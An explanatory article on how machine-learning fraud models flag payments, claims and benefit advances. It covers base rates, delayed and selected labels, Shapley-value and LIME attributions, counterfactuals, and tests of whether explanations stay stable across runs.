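# Explainability and consistency checks on AI fraud detection

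## How a fraud model flags a case and what can be checked

AI fraud detection uses machine-learning models to estimate how likely it is that a payment, an insurance claim or a request for benefits is fraudulent. Banks, online merchants, insurers and government agencies run these models on far more cases than their staff could read. Depending on the estimate, a customer's card may stop working, a claim may go to an investigator, or an advance on a first benefit payment may arrive late or not at all. Explainability methods give reasons for a model's score on a case, and consistency checks test whether the system treats related cases in related ways. People need both largely because it is hard to check the system's decisions against whether fraud actually occurred.

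### From a payment or a claim to a decision

Suppose a bank customer sends £900 at two in the morning, from a phone she bought that week, to someone she has never paid before. The bank's system first turns this event into features, the input values that a model works on. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of instant-payment fraud, has a plausible list of them: the amount, the hour, the channel, whether the device and the payee are new to the sender, and her record over the past 90 days. It also includes the receiving account's age and type, the number of payments it has settled, and any fraud markers or open reports against it. Some features are comparisons, such as how the £900 compares with what she usually sends. Others are out of date, because the simulator's data on the receiver lag by 12 hours, so a fraud report filed at eight the previous evening would not yet count.

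The model has learned from past payments, each labeled as fraud or not fraud. It combines the features into a fraud score, a number that expresses how likely the case is to be fraud. The scorer in *PixSim* uses up to 200 small decision trees, each of which sorts the payment by a few questions and slightly raises or lowers the total. No single rule produces the score, so explaining it takes a separate method.

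A flag marks a case as suspicious, whatever happens to the case next. A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a case or sends it for review. Many systems have two thresholds. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a scheme in which the system approves cases with scores up to the lower threshold and blocks those with scores from the upper threshold. Scores between the two form the review band, where a human analyst decides. At the online merchant in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), the band ran from 500 to 617 on a scale of 1,000, but fixed rules also sent some purchases to review whatever their score. An explanation of the score would not explain why those purchases went to review.

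The threshold is a business choice, not a property of the model. The payments company Stripe lets each merchant pick a risk setting, which determines the blocking threshold, according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*. Payments with the same score can therefore go through at one merchant and be blocked at another. Payments of only "elevated" risk go through by default, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, but on some plans the merchant can put them in a review queue.

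New claimants of Universal Credit, a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests. Its public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model that takes in claim data in real time and returns a probability of fraud. A high-risk request goes to an employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines it. The employee is not shown the score or told that a model sent the case, and some of the cases are controls, included to guard against reviewer bias.

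The model therefore cannot refuse a request by itself, but it can delay payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, reports a median wait of one day for flagged requests that the employee then approved, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had picked out. DWP withholds the model's architecture and training data under freedom-of-information law and publishes no threshold, so outsiders have very little information with which to check the system.

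### Why most flags can be wrong

Because fraud is rare, most of the payments a model flags can be legitimate even if it catches most of the fraud. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of the fraud and flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments will flag 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 legitimate ones. About 14% of the flagged payments are then fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
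|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Of 5,795 flags, 800 (about 14%) are correct. The other 4,995 are false positives, legitimate cases that the system flagged. In general, if a share p of cases is fraudulent, and the model flags a share c of the fraudulent cases and a share f of the legitimate ones, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first.

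False positives make up 0.5% of all legitimate payments, which is the false-positive rate, and 86% of all flags. The two percentages are easy to confuse. A vendor who quotes the first and a customer-service manager who complains about the second may both be describing the same system correctly. Overall accuracy is less useful than either figure, because the model in the example gets 99.5% of payments right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99.9%.

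Even if the model caught all 1,000 frauds, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would raise it to 62%.

The fraud rate in the test data matters just as much, but readers of performance claims tend to overlook it. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) sets its threshold to keep false positives within a chosen limit. On 118,108 test payments, of which 3.4% were fraudulent, its main model caught 28.1% of the fraud and flagged 0.167% of the legitimate payments. That is roughly 1,140 right flags and 190 wrong ones, so 86% of the flags were right. If the same two rates held in a stream with 0.1% fraud, a million payments would yield about 280 right flags and 1,670 wrong ones, so only 14% of the flags would be right.

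Some test sets are designed to contain a higher share of fraud than real traffic. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which tests a language-model agent on payment fraud, uses a benchmark that keeps every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the legitimate payments. As a result, 5.04% of its 16,140 payments are fraudulent. The paper notes that this sampling does not affect the share of fraud caught, but that precision and the share of payments blocked apply only to the benchmark, not to the company's real traffic.

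DWP is testing a model that would choose which Universal Credit claims get a full review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The article cites a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, as saying that 21% of such reviews find a payment error. If that is right, the new model has to beat a rate of roughly 21%, though this figure covers payment errors of any kind, not only fraud.

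### Why the errors are hard to see

The worked example included the correct answer. A real fraud team has to wait to learn whether a case was fraud, and for some cases it never finds out.

Banks often learn of a fraud only when a customer reports it, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their card statements. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) reports that fraud labels arrive fairly quickly, whereas most legitimate payments are labelled only after a fixed waiting period. For newly opened accounts, *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) notes that the behaviour that reveals a fraudster can appear days or weeks after the application details. A team that evaluates last week's decisions today will therefore count some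 of last week's fraud as legitimate.

That can make a system look worse than it is as well as better. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 466 accounts, only 81 of which were on the list of known fraudsters, a precision of 17%. The researchers then checked a sample of 20 of the 385 unlabelled accounts. The platform had since deactivated all 20, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. From this, the researchers estimated that the true precision was at least 87%. The sample is small, and the estimate relies on the platform's own later decisions being correct.

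A blocked case is a harder problem than a late report. If the bank stops the £900 transfer, it never learns whether the customer would have disputed it. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) describe the common practice of labelling such cases as fraud anyway and training the next model on them. They simulated this with more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. At each of four steps they trained a new model, adding the earlier models' flags to the fraud labels, and set the threshold so that the false-positive rate appeared to be 5%. Measured against the real labels, the rate for older applicants rose from 8% at the first step to 30% at the last. This happened because wrongly blocked applicants were labelled as fraudsters, so blocking similar applicants counted as correct.

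Benefit requests get a label only if somebody investigates them. DWP's assessment counts a referral as correct if the employee reviewing it refused payment, so a legitimate claimant whom the employee wrongly turned down counts in the model's favour. DWP also sends employees a random sample of low-risk requests, which is a real strength because otherwise no one would find the fraud that the model misses. From this sample, DWP concludes that the model is 2.9 times more effective than random selection at finding fraudulent requests.

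It is unclear how the department arrived at its ratio of 2.9 between the fraud rate among flagged requests and the rate in a mixed sample. It says that it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" for the comparison. If this meant half and half, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the mixed sample at least half the fraud rate of the flagged group. Presumably it means something else, such as equal sampling rates. The ratio also doesn't show what share of flags are right, which would be 2.9% if the mixed sample's fraud rate were 1%, and 58% if it were 20%. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's permanent secretary (Schofield, 2025) concedes that DWP has no random enquiry programme to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent. DWP infers that it lost between £0m and £60m to fraud and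 error in 2024–25 on £0.8 billion of advances, or 0% to 7.5% of the money.

Accuracy figures for fraud models therefore come from a sample selected partly through earlier decisions. The *SR-Fraud* benchmark, for instance, contains only payments that an earlier control had allowed. More data of the same kind will not fix this selection problem. Deng proves that, without some assumption about the labels that have not yet arrived, the same observed record is consistent with today's automatic decisions being all correct or all wrong.

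Deng proposes auditing a random sample of the cases that the system would otherwise settle alone, and letting it act alone only where recent audits support that. For one simulated day of online payments, the evidence came from 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, of payments that the system would have approved. Of those payments, 85 (1.3%) were fraudulent. The cautious upper estimate was 1.9%, below the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments without a human. The other 490 went to review, and analysts also audited 308 of the automatic approvals. This reasoning assumes that the risk had not changed since the audits.

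Blocking fared worse than approving. Deng allowed automatic blocks only if no more than 5% of the blocked cases were legitimate, and in two of the three main datasets the audits never supported any. A system in which 86% of flags are wrong far exceeds that limit.

### Erratic decisions and manipulated ones

If the £900 transfer was legitimate but the bank blocked it, the most likely reason is that the payment looked like fraud and the model applied the patterns it had learned. A wrong decision of this kind can be consistent and accurately explained, and many of the 4,995 false positives may well be like it.

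A decision is erratic if it depends on something irrelevant or on chance. The block would be erratic if it depended on a capital letter in the payment reference, or on the random seed (the arbitrary starting number) that the engineers used in training. In *PixSim*, with fraud at 0.0056% of payments, a routine stopping rule ended training too early on six out of ten seeds, before the model had learned the features that distinguish victims. The payments flagged by the finished model would therefore have depended partly on the seed.

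A decision is manipulated if someone has altered the inputs, the training data, the model, the threshold or the record. Fraudsters routinely alter the inputs, changing their details until some combination gets through. Altering anything else requires more access. An attacker might feed mislabelled cases into the training data, or an employee might raise the threshold for a week and edit the log afterwards.

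A single case is often not enough to distinguish erratic model behaviour from manipulation, because a changed outcome looks the same whether a retraining run or an insider caused it. A tester can expose erratic behaviour by running cases again with small changes. This test may miss manipulation, which can leave the model's behaviour quite regular. If an employee raises the threshold, for example, the change affects every case alike, and a tester can detect it only by comparing the current threshold with the approved setting or with a copy of the log that the employee could not edit.

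### What an explanation answers and what a consistency check answers

An explanation of one decision shows why that case got its score. For the transfer, it might list the new payee as the main reason and the hour as a minor one. One way to produce such an explanation is with Shapley values, which divide a score among the features. Most fraud models need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has scored the case. A description of the whole model shows which features it relies on across all its cases, and these can differ a good deal from the ones that mattered in a single decision. The amount may matter more than any other feature across a million payments and hardly at all for this one, so a bank that sends the customer a list of its model's most important features has not told her why it stopped her transfer.

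A consistency check tests whether related cases get decisions that are related as they should be. The tester changes a payment in a specified way, then compares the scores before and after against a written rule for how the score must respond (a metamorphic relation). This doesn't require knowing whether the payment was fraudulent, so the check works when labels are late or missing. It will not catch a mistake that the model makes every time. An explanation sometimes can, for example when it shows that a new phone raised the score and the reader knows that customers buy new phones for ordinary reasons.

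## Explaining why one case was flagged

An analyst who sees that a purchase was flagged with a score of 85 wants to know which details of the purchase produced that score. The usual explanation is a list of attributions, each of which is the part of the score that an explanation method assigns to one feature. The list depends on choices that the analyst's screen rarely shows. These choices are easiest to see in a model small enough to write out in full.

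Suppose an online shop scores purchases on three yes/no features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. N means that the customer is using a new device, A that the amount is unusual for her, and C that the goods are going to a foreign address. The model is

score = 10 + 20N + 15A + 10C + 30NA

and the threshold is 60. The final term adds 30 points only when a new device and an unusual amount occur together, as they might when a thief has taken over an account. This purchase has all three features, so it scores 10 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 30 = 85 and the system flags it.

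### Dividing the score with Shapley values

The 10 points for foreign delivery belong to C. The 30 points for the combination are harder to assign because they apply only when N and A are both present. Starting from a purchase with none of the features, switching on N adds 20 points, and then switching on A adds 45. In the reverse order, A adds 15 and N adds 50.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For a model, each feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output when it is added, over every order in which the features could be added.

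| Order of switching on | N adds | A adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, A, C | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| N, C, A | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| C, N, A | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| A, N, C | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| A, C, N | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| C, A, N | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 30 | 10 |

The new device therefore gets 35 points, the unusual amount 30 and the foreign delivery 10. The new device and the unusual amount each keep their own points and take half of the 30 they share. Most people seem to divide shared points this way. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) asked 34 people to divide 60 points of disease risk between a fever and a cough that raised the risk only in combination, and the most common answer was an equal split.

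With M features, the general formula for the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score when the features in S have the case's values and the rest have baseline values. The baseline here is the purchase with none of the features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For N, the empty set has weight 1/3 and a change of 20, {A} has weight 1/6 and a change of 50, {C} has weight 1/6 and a change of 20, and {A, C} has weight 1/3 and a change of 50. The weighted sum is again 35.

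Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to rely on it more. This proof is the main reason for SHAP's standing, but it takes v as given, and there are several reasonable ways to define v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that these definitions give very different attributions for the same prediction, so a bank cannot use the proof to choose among them.

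### The choice of baseline

The attributions 35, 30 and 10 add up to 75, which is the gap between this purchase and a baseline purchase that scores 10. Suppose the baseline is instead a purchase with a new device (N) but nothing else unusual, which scores 30. N then gets 0 because both purchases have it. The unusual amount gets 45 because it is now always added to a purchase that already has a new device. Foreign delivery still gets 10.

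| Baseline | Baseline score | N | A | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 10 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 75 |
| New device only | 30 | 0 | 45 | 10 | 55 |

The main reason has changed from the device to the amount, although the model and the purchase are the same. Both lists are correct. The first explains why the purchase scored higher than an ordinary one, and the second explains why it scored higher than a purchase by someone else who had just bought a phone. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend reading attributions as contrasts with chosen reference cases.

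In practice the baseline is usually a set of past cases, called the background data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the attribution against a set is the average of the attributions against each of its members. In the toy model, if a share p of the background customers have a new device and none has either of the other features, N gets 35(1 − p) and A gets 30 + 15p, which are equal at p = 10%. If a shop refreshed its background data just after a popular phone went on sale, p could rise above 10%, and "unusual amount" would then replace "new device" at the top of the list.

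*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background data as part of what SHAP computes rather than a numerical detail. Drawing a new random sample of that data can also change the answer from one run to the next. A reviewer who receives a list of reasons should therefore ask for the background data as well.

Every choice of baseline influences the explanation. A row of zeros is a common default, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can give counterintuitive results, because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. In a fraud model, an account age of zero means the account was opened today, which is itself suspicious. Recent approved payments are usually a better baseline, because an analyst wants to know how the flagged payment differs from those that went through.

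### Counterfactuals from the same model

A counterfactual explanation states what change would have kept the system from flagging the case. In the toy model, the purchase would score 10 + 15 + 10 = 35 without the new device and 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 with a normal amount. Both scores are below the threshold of 60, so either change clears the flag. With a domestic address the purchase would still score 75, so changing C alone does not clear it.

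These results do not follow from the attributions. Removing N lowers the score by 50 points rather than the 35 attributed to it, because the 30 shared points are also lost. Against the new-device baseline, N has an attribution of 0, but removing it still clears the flag, so the zero does not mean that the device was irrelevant.

Unlike attributions, counterfactuals also depend on the threshold. If the shop raised the threshold to 80, a domestic address would be enough to clear the purchase. If the shop lowered it to 30, clearing the purchase would take at least two changes, such as a familiar device and a normal amount, which would bring the score to 20.

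Real models have numeric features and far more of them, so software has to search for a nearby case on the other side of the threshold. There are usually many such cases, and some are useless to the customer, who can order from her old phone but cannot have opened her account two years earlier. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) discusses a subtler problem. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would need $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she is older, but either assumption may be wrong. In a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, the region of approved applications can be so irregular that saving a little more would cause her to be refused again.

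Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model's behaviour unless it stays valid throughout some region around it or around the original case. They propose printing that region on a card next to the counterfactual. A fraud team's card could state, for example, that the purchase would have passed at any amount below £400 from this device if the delivery address stayed the same. That statement would also help a thief, which is one reason the legal use of counterfactuals is contentious.

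### How TreeInterpreter, TreeSHAP and LIME compute attributions

The number of subsets grows from eight with three features to over a billion with 30, so no fraud system evaluates the formula directly. Many fraud models consist of decision trees, and two common shortcuts use the structure of those trees.

To compare them, suppose the shop trained on 100 purchases. Of these, 40 had both a new device and an unusual amount, 10 had only the new device, 10 had only the unusual amount and 40 had neither. Half of each group went abroad. The average score is 44.5. We can draw the toy model as a tree that splits on N first, then on A, then on C. Swapping N and A produces a different tree that gives every purchase the same score.

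TreeInterpreter, which uses a method by Ando Saabas, follows the flagged purchase down the tree. At each split, it credits the change in the training purchases' average score to the feature used there. If the tree splits on N first, the averages are 44.5, 71, 80 and 85, so N gets 26.5, A gets 9 and C gets 5. If it splits on A first, the averages are 44.5, 70, 80 and 85, so A gets 25.5 and N gets only 10. TreeInterpreter uses only the order in which the tree splits, whereas Shapley values average over all orders.

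The top split gains credit in this example because new devices and unusual amounts usually occur together, so the split on one gets credit for both. The bias can also go the other way. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found that splits near the top get much less credit than those near the bottom in trees that add points only when several conditions all hold. When Lundberg, Erion and Lee altered a small disease model to depend more on a cough, the tree split on the cough first, and the cough's credit fell from 40 points to 25.

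TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced as the remedy, applies the Shapley formula to trees. For each set of known features, it needs the average score when the others are unknown. The original, path-dependent version finds this by going down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the branch that matches the flagged purchase. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases in each. Doing this separately for every set would take far too long, so the algorithm goes through the tree once, tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. If the model has many trees, it adds up their results. Lundberg and his colleagues report explaining a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

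*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the weighting is correct only if the features are independent. Suppose only A is known in the tree with N at the top. Half of all training purchases had a new device, so the algorithm gives the two branches equal weight and gets 55. But 80% of purchases with an unusual amount had a new device, so their true average is 70.

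The newer, interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this by using background data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that the method replaces values in a background purchase with those of the flagged one, regardless of the other features. The method then averages the Shapley values over the whole background set.

| Method | Feature at the top of the tree | N | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
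| TreeInterpreter | N | 26.5 | 9 | 5 |
| TreeInterpreter | A | 10 | 25.5 | 5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | N | 25.75 | 9.75 | 5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | A | 11.5 | 24 | 5 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | either | 19 | 16.5 | 5 |

Every row adds up to 40.5, the gap between 85 and the average of 44.5, so checking the total would not reveal a problem. Only the interventional version gives the same answer for both trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), from the card company Discover, shows the same defect in the path-dependent version, using two trees with identical outputs but different leading features. If a bank retrained its model and got one with the same outputs but a different tree structure, the reasons it gives for flagging a case could change.

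A reviewer can tell which version a team uses from one software setting, "feature_perturbation". According to Filom and colleagues, "interventional" had become the default by 2023, and the documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 background cases. The reviewer can also ask which scale the attributions use. For a model that classifies cases, TreeSHAP often divides up the log-odds of fraud, not the probability, in which case an attribution of 0.4 does not mean 40 percentage points.

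LIME treats the model as a black box, so the model doesn't have to be built from trees. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it as a way to explain any classifier by approximating it near one case with a simpler model. The software makes altered copies of the case, runs the model to score them, and gives more weight to the copies closer to the original. It then fits a short linear formula to the results and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

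If the copies are all eight combinations of the toy model's features, and a copy's weight is divided by four for each feature that differs from the flagged purchase, the best-fitting formula gives 44 points to N, 39 to A and 10 to C. If all the copies have equal weight, the points are 35, 30 and 10, as with the first Shapley baseline. If the weights fall off very steeply, the points for N and A approach 50 and 45, the amounts the score drops when each is removed from this purchase.

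So whoever sets the weighting decides what the coefficients measure. The formula also doesn't fit the flagged purchase exactly. With the quarter weighting, it gives 83.8 instead of 85. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb and can violate the properties they want. They worked out the weights that make the same kind of fit return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

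### What correlated features do to attributions

Fraud features are highly correlated. For example, a new device often comes with a new location, and a new account has few past payments. Attribution methods have two main ways of handling this correlation, and both have drawbacks.

Interventional methods ignore correlations between features when they fill in a missing one, so the model may be given an account that is one day old and has 90 days of payment history. No such account exists, so the model was never trained to score one sensibly. LIME has the same weakness when it alters features independently of each other.

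Conditional methods fill in the missing features using only cases that resemble the flagged one in its known features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Merrick and Taly illustrate the problem with a removals company whose model hires every man and no women. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, although the model ignores lifting. Kernel SHAP, which breaks the correlation, gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. In a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional version gave credit to all seven.

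In a check of a fraud system, a conditional explanation might make a nationality field look influential when the model has no access to it, or it might spread the influence of a field the model does use over several harmless ones. Filom and colleagues describe interventional attributions as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data. Someone auditing what a model does should generally want interventional attributions, even though they rely on unrealistic combinations of field values.

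Researchers disagree about which version of Shapley values is normal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Günther and colleagues call the interventional one common. A reader who sees only "explained with SHAP" in a model's documentation therefore can't tell which version was used.

Correlation is a particular problem when the aim is to find a tampered input. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) simulated two sensors with dependent readings and an attack on one of them. In some settings, a test based on Shapley values identified the untouched sensor as the one attacked, and the probability of this mistake approached one as the attack grew. An investigator who uses attributions to work out which field a fraudster altered faces much the same problem, although payment data differ from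 sensor readings.

Near-duplicate features can also cause reasons to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the shop records the new device in two columns, "first seen today" and "device age under a week", and the model divides N's effect equally between them. Each column gets 17.5 points, so the unusual amount, with 30, ranks first even though the device accounts for 35 in total. Adding up the attributions of related columns before ranking fixes this. Filom and colleagues discuss methods that divide credit first among groups of features and then within each group, which can also make the attributions more stable.

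### Explaining models of sequences and networks

So far every case has been one row of features. Some fraud models instead take a customer's recent payments in order, so they can detect patterns such as a £1 test purchase followed minutes later by one for £900. An explanation can then assign credit to a whole payment, to one field across all the payments, or to a single field of a single payment. With 50 payments of ten fields each, the last option produces 500 attributions, which is too many to read. A practical compromise is to group the older payments and treat only the latest few separately.

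Removing a payment is also less straightforward than replacing a value. One can blank it out, replace it with an average payment, or delete it and close the gap, which changes the time between the payments on either side. Each choice is a different baseline and can give a different result. Even a correct list of payments may omit their order, which an analyst needs most. Splitting the credit equally between the £1 purchase and the £900 one is correct in the same sense as 35 and 30 in the toy model, but it doesn't show that the purchases were suspicious because one came just before the other.

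Most sequence models are neural networks, which can be explained with faster methods than trying out subsets. Sundararajan and Najmi compare Shapley values with one such method, integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case and adds up how strongly the score responds to each feature along the way. If the toy model's features can take fractional values between 0 and 1, this method also gives 35, 30 and 10. It only works when the score changes smoothly, so it cannot be used on decision trees. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP works backwards through the network's layers, dividing the score among the parts of each layer until it reaches the inputs.

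Network models score an account partly by the accounts it deals with. A new account may score high because it receives money from three others that all share a phone number with a known mule account (one used to pass on stolen funds). A list of the new account's own features would miss this, so the explanation must also identify the relevant links and neighbouring accounts. GNNExplainer, a widely used tool for this, searches for a small part of the network and a few features that are enough on their own to nearly reproduce the score.

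*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) combines GNNExplainer with Shapley values in a single three-part display for investigators. According to the paper, the parts can contradict one another, leaving the investigator to decide between them, and often only people who know payment fraud can read the display. The tests used synthetic data from J.P. Morgan with rather simple fraud patterns, so they give little indication of how well the display would work on a real laundering network.

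### Models that people can read directly

A model that needs no separate explanation avoids these problems. A scorecard gives a fixed number of points for each feature and adds them up. An explainable boosting machine is more flexible. It combines many small trees, but each tree uses at most two features, so the finished model reduces to one curve per feature and one grid for each pair of features it includes. Amsterdam chose a model of this kind to screen welfare applications.

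The toy model is of this readable type, with one pair term. A scorecard without that term would give the purchase 55 points and let it through. The shop could compensate by raising the points for N and A, but then everyone with a new phone would score higher, whatever they were buying.

The argument for readable models is that the model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful. Günther and colleagues note that when a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each SHAP value is that feature's own term, centred on its average, and a plot of the values correctly shows how the score changes with the feature. This no longer holds when features interact. In one of their examples, a heart-disease model's SHAP values for age rise with age across patients, yet for the patient being explained, the predicted risk falls as age increases.

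Even with a readable model, anyone who ranks reasons by how far they set a customer apart has to choose a baseline to compare her with. In Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value. Foreign delivery is worth 10 points in the toy model but gets only 5 in the comparison of tree methods, because half of the training purchases also went abroad.

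In *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, Mendes de Lima and Pisani (2026) tested five kinds of model on three datasets of card payments. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like a scorecard, had the best balanced accuracy on two of the three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fraudulent payments and the share of legitimate payments that a model classifies correctly. They take this result as a sign that interpretable models may suit fraud detection.

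The other reported figures are less encouraging. One dataset has 284,807 payments, of which 492 are fraudulent. At the reported rates, logistic regression would catch about 447 of the frauds and wrongly flag roughly 6,800 legitimate payments. A random forest would catch about 405 and wrongly flag around 50. Few banks would accept thousands of extra false positives to catch 42 more frauds. Balanced accuracy obscures this difference because it uses the false-positive rate, which is low for both models.

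The comparison is not quite fair to logistic regression either. The study reports one operating point for each model, and a higher threshold would have reduced the false positives but missed some fraud. It also classes random forests as interpretable, although its own had up to 200 trees, which nobody can read as a whole. A better test would set both models to the same number of false positives and compare how much fraud each catches. If the gap is small, a bank has little reason to prefer the model it cannot read.

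Readability also depends on the features. In the same dataset, 28 of the 30 inputs are anonymous mixtures of the original fields, with names such as V14. A logistic regression on these inputs has visible weights, but an analyst learns nothing from "V14 was low". A bank has the same problem if its scorecard uses another company's risk score as an input.

### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose the shop has settled on a baseline, uses interventional TreeSHAP and gets 35 points for the new device. This means the model scores the purchase higher because N equals 1. It doesn't show that the new device caused fraud, or even that it is a sign of fraud outside the model. Günther and colleagues list interpreting SHAP values causally as a common mistake. If the customer went back to her old phone, her score would drop, but this wouldn't change whether she or a thief was placing the order.

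The attribution also does not depend on whether the input was true. The customer may have had the same phone for three years but cleared her browser's cookies, so the shop's software no longer recognised it. N is then wrongly set to 1, and it still gets exactly 35 points. Someone has to check the device record to catch this error.

The attribution also doesn't show whether the flag was right. A thief's purchase and a birthday present for the customer's sister in Canada might both involve a new device, an unusual amount and a foreign address. The model receives the same three inputs for both, so both score 85, with the same attributions of 35, 30 and 10.

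## Testing whether an explanation can be relied on

Before a bank acts on an explanation for a fraud flag, someone should test whether the explanation is faithful and stable. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and stable to the extent that it stays the same when the software computes it again or the case changes slightly. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, software that gave "new device" as the main reason for every flag would be perfectly stable but unfaithful for many flags.

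A validator, who checks a model independently of the team that built it, can test both properties in five steps. She fixes and records the baseline, reruns the explainer with new random seeds, compares the top reasons across runs, compares them with those from a second method, and changes the named features to see whether the score moves as it should.

### Recording the baseline and rerunning the explainer

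The record of the baseline should include the file of background cases, not just a note that the team used "recent approved payments". It should also include the model version, the explainer's version and settings, and the scale of the attributions. Otherwise, a validator who gets different reasons from the team's cannot tell whether the explainer is noisy or someone has refreshed the background data.

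She then explains the same case several times, changing only the random seed. The reasons can differ between runs because general-purpose SHAP software tries only a random sample of the possible feature combinations, and many teams draw the background cases at random.

In the toy shop model, the unusual amount replaces the new device as the main reason once more than 10% of the background customers have a new device. If 8% of all the shop's customers have one, the device should come first, with 32.2 points to the amount's 31.2. But if each run draws 100 background customers at random, more than ten of them will have a new device in over one run in six, and the unusual amount will come first in those runs.

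### Comparing the top reasons

Analysts usually see only the top few reasons, so the comparison should focus on those. The top-k Jaccard distance between two runs is

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of the k features with the largest attributions in each run. Suppose one run gives new device, unusual amount and new payee, and another gives new device, late hour and account age. The lists share one feature and contain five different features between them, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Two top-3 lists that share two features have a distance of 0.5, and lists that share none have a distance of 1.

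The distance ignores order, so two lists with the same three reasons in a different order have a distance of 0. A validator should therefore also count how often the leading reason changes. Features that lowered the score can have large attributions, but they are not reasons for a flag, so it makes sense to leave them out of both lists.

### How often SHAP's reasons change

Hwang and colleagues ran this kind of test on four public datasets, two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes, but none about fraud. They trained five kinds of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, and explained each test case five times with 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. This gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case.

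The researchers separately measured how much the reasons changed because of the explainer and because of the model. For the explainer, they kept the trained model and drew new background rows. For the model, they retrained it with new seeds and kept the explainer's settings. Retraining generally changed the reasons more on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, and drawing new background rows changed them more on the two with about 45,000. The separation is imperfect because the explainer's seed did not fully control which feature combinations the software tried.

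The explanations looked much more stable on some metrics than on others. With the trained model fixed, the straight-line distance between two sets of attributions almost never exceeded the reference level set using simulated random explanations. But for one of the neural networks, the FT-Transformer, the top three features differed in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4% on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes. A third metric, rank-biased overlap, compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. On Give Me Some Credit, it exceeded its reference level in 23% to 42% of comparisons for three of the five models.

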